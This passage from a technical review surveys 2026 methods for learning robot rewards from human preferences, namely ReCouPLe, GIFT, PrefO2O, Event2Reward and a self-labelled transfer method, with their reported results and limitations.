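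At test time the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, a network trained only on picking got 17 per cent of the swapped comparisons right, so it mostly chose the smaller red cube. Training on all four tasks without reasons raised this to 53 per cent, and strict ReCouPLe reached 96 per cent. With object positions, sizes and colours as input and only two tasks in training, accuracy on picking was 60 per cent without reasons and 82 per cent with them. It was still 78 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

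Swapping the colours severely tests one known correlation but leaves everything else the same. Hwang and colleagues also tested a new task, picking up a puck and placing it on a goal, after training on pushing and on versions of both tasks with a wall in the way. Accuracy rose from 55 per cent without reasons to 66 per cent with strict ReCouPLe. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so this is modest transfer to a closely related task.

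None of the reasons came from people. In the cube tasks the reason was always correct, and in the puck tasks a program drew it from the parts of the true reward, usually picking one that favoured the chosen trajectory. A wrong reason could do more harm than none. If someone picks the large red cube for its size but says "because it is red", training will make the learned reward depend on colour and not on size.

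People sometimes give reasons that don't match their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies and explain why. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some justified the rejected reply by praising details found only in it. Reasons are presumably more reliable when nothing has been swapped, and the replies were text rather than robot movements, but the experiment does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice.

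Another way to add detail is to mark what happens within a trajectory. In *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), annotators record events such as a robot dropping a cup. The drop shows that the robot is less far along in its task than it was just before. On four simulated tasks, training a progress model on these records improved the resulting policies more than training it on preferences between whole trajectories. The records are also fairly easy to check. GPT-5.6 Sol and independent human annotators agreed on the main type of event in 88 per cent of 8,146 trajectories.

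### Inferring the intent

In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) use a language model's general knowledge instead of asking the person for more input. Their robot learns its reward from demonstrations, but they say the method would also work with a reward learned from preferences. If someone demonstrates packing a paintbrush into a backpack, the learned reward depends on the distance to the paintbrush, so it provides no guidance about modelling clay.

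GIFT gives GPT-4o descriptions of the demonstrations alongside ordinary trajectories, such as the shortest path, and asks what the person is trying to achieve. The answer might be "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the language model matches each one to a training object with the same role or labels it a distractor. The clay becomes a paintbrush, while a toothbrush becomes a distractor. The robot then evaluates

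new reward(ξ) = R(f(ξ)),

where R is the old reward function, unchanged, and f(ξ) is the new trajectory with its objects replaced by their counterparts. The robot's own movements stay as they are.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They compared it with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or with the same language model but no inferred intent. They measured how often each method picked the trajectory the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 per cent when packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and by 7 per cent when moving a mug or sweeping around a spill. A physical robot arm also ranked unfamiliar objects sensibly in two of the tasks.

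If the inferred intent is wrong, the robot will misjudge whole categories of objects. The paintbrush demonstration fits "set aside painting supplies" as well as "pack art supplies", but the first intent would make the clay a distractor. Amin and colleagues report that the language model can vary unpredictably in how broadly it describes the intent, and their method can't yet abstain when it is uncertain. In the tests, the researchers chose an intent for each task that they could state in a few words, but people's actual preferences may not be so easy to state.

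The paper also proves a bound on the error from replacing objects. If R changes smoothly with the similarity between states, the new score differs from R(ξ) by at most a constant times the total dissimilarity between the states and their replacements. But R(ξ) is the score the old reward function would have given the unfamiliar objects directly, and there was no reason to trust that score. The similarity also depends on the inferred intent. The bound therefore can't show that the new score is close to what the person wants.

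GIFT handles new objects in familiar roles, so it covers only some changes of environment. In the route example, matching a hilly route to its nearest flat counterpart would discard the difference in energy use, which the passenger might care about.

### Reusing answers from other tasks

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the extra information from people's answers about other tasks. Someone who has judged a robot closing drawers and pressing buttons has probably favoured direct, steady movements, and may want the same when it opens a door. PrefO2O collects 100 human comparisons for each earlier task and none for the new one.

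An encoder turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. It has a separate input layer for each task, so robots with different joints and sensors can share the rest of the encoder. For each comparison, the program subtracts one trajectory's list from the other's and compresses the result into a point in a shared space. Training moves the points from different tasks into the same region, while a classifier ensures that each point still shows which trajectory the person chose. The program also learns a reward model that is a starting point for the new task.

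In the new task, the program pairs up trajectories from the current policy and matches these pairs to the old comparisons. The matching uses optimal transport, in a form that looks for a correspondence between two sets of points that preserves the distances within each set. Every new pair then receives the majority answer of the old comparisons that match it, with a confidence of

largest share of the vote × exp(−reconstruction error / average error on the old tasks).

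The reconstruction error measures how poorly the shared space represents the new pair. Suppose the matching old comparisons have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and people chose A, A and B. The program records "A" with a share of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the reconstruction error is average, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29. If it is three times the average, the confidence drops to 0.04, and the answer has almost no effect on the reward.

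Wang and colleagues report that, in simulated manipulation and walking tasks, PrefO2O beat the earlier transfer methods and matched or exceeded ordinary preference learning with answers generated from the true reward. Transferring between robot bodies reduced performance by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved objects to a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches the raw trajectories, succeeded in 2 and 1 attempts, respectively. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but PrefO2O did better on both tasks.

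The preferences that transferred were mostly about competence. Trajectories further in the direction of the chosen ones in the shared space tended to make faster progress towards the object, follow straighter paths and, less strongly, move more smoothly. Nearly everyone wants these qualities in nearly every manipulation task, so they are an easy case for transfer.

Answers predicted from earlier tasks can still be wrong for a new one. A fast, direct approach is good for closing a drawer but bad for bringing a spoon to someone's face. The confidence score wouldn't necessarily detect this error, because it measures whether a pair resembles the old data and whether the old answers agree, not whether the person's priorities are the same. Without human answers about the new task, nothing else would detect it either. Wang and colleagues assume that the tasks are related, and they describe it as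 an open problem when preferences depend on something absent from all the earlier tasks.

The matching could also get every answer backwards. Swapping the two trajectories in every new pair would reverse all the correct answers but leave the distances between the pairs' differences unchanged. A matching based only on those distances would therefore give the same answers in both cases, and one set would be entirely wrong. The compression step may prevent this by treating the two orders differently, and the good results suggest that such reversals were uncommon in the tests.

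*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses a fixed list of possible preferences instead of matching. A program learns from labelled tasks to recognise which preference a demonstration expresses, then labels the demonstrations of a new task. In simulation, its labels were 96.4 per cent accurate, and the robot followed the requested preference 24.4 percentage points more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The demonstrations must already contain the relevant behaviour, and the program cannot leave a demonstration unlabelled when it expresses a preference that isn't on the list.
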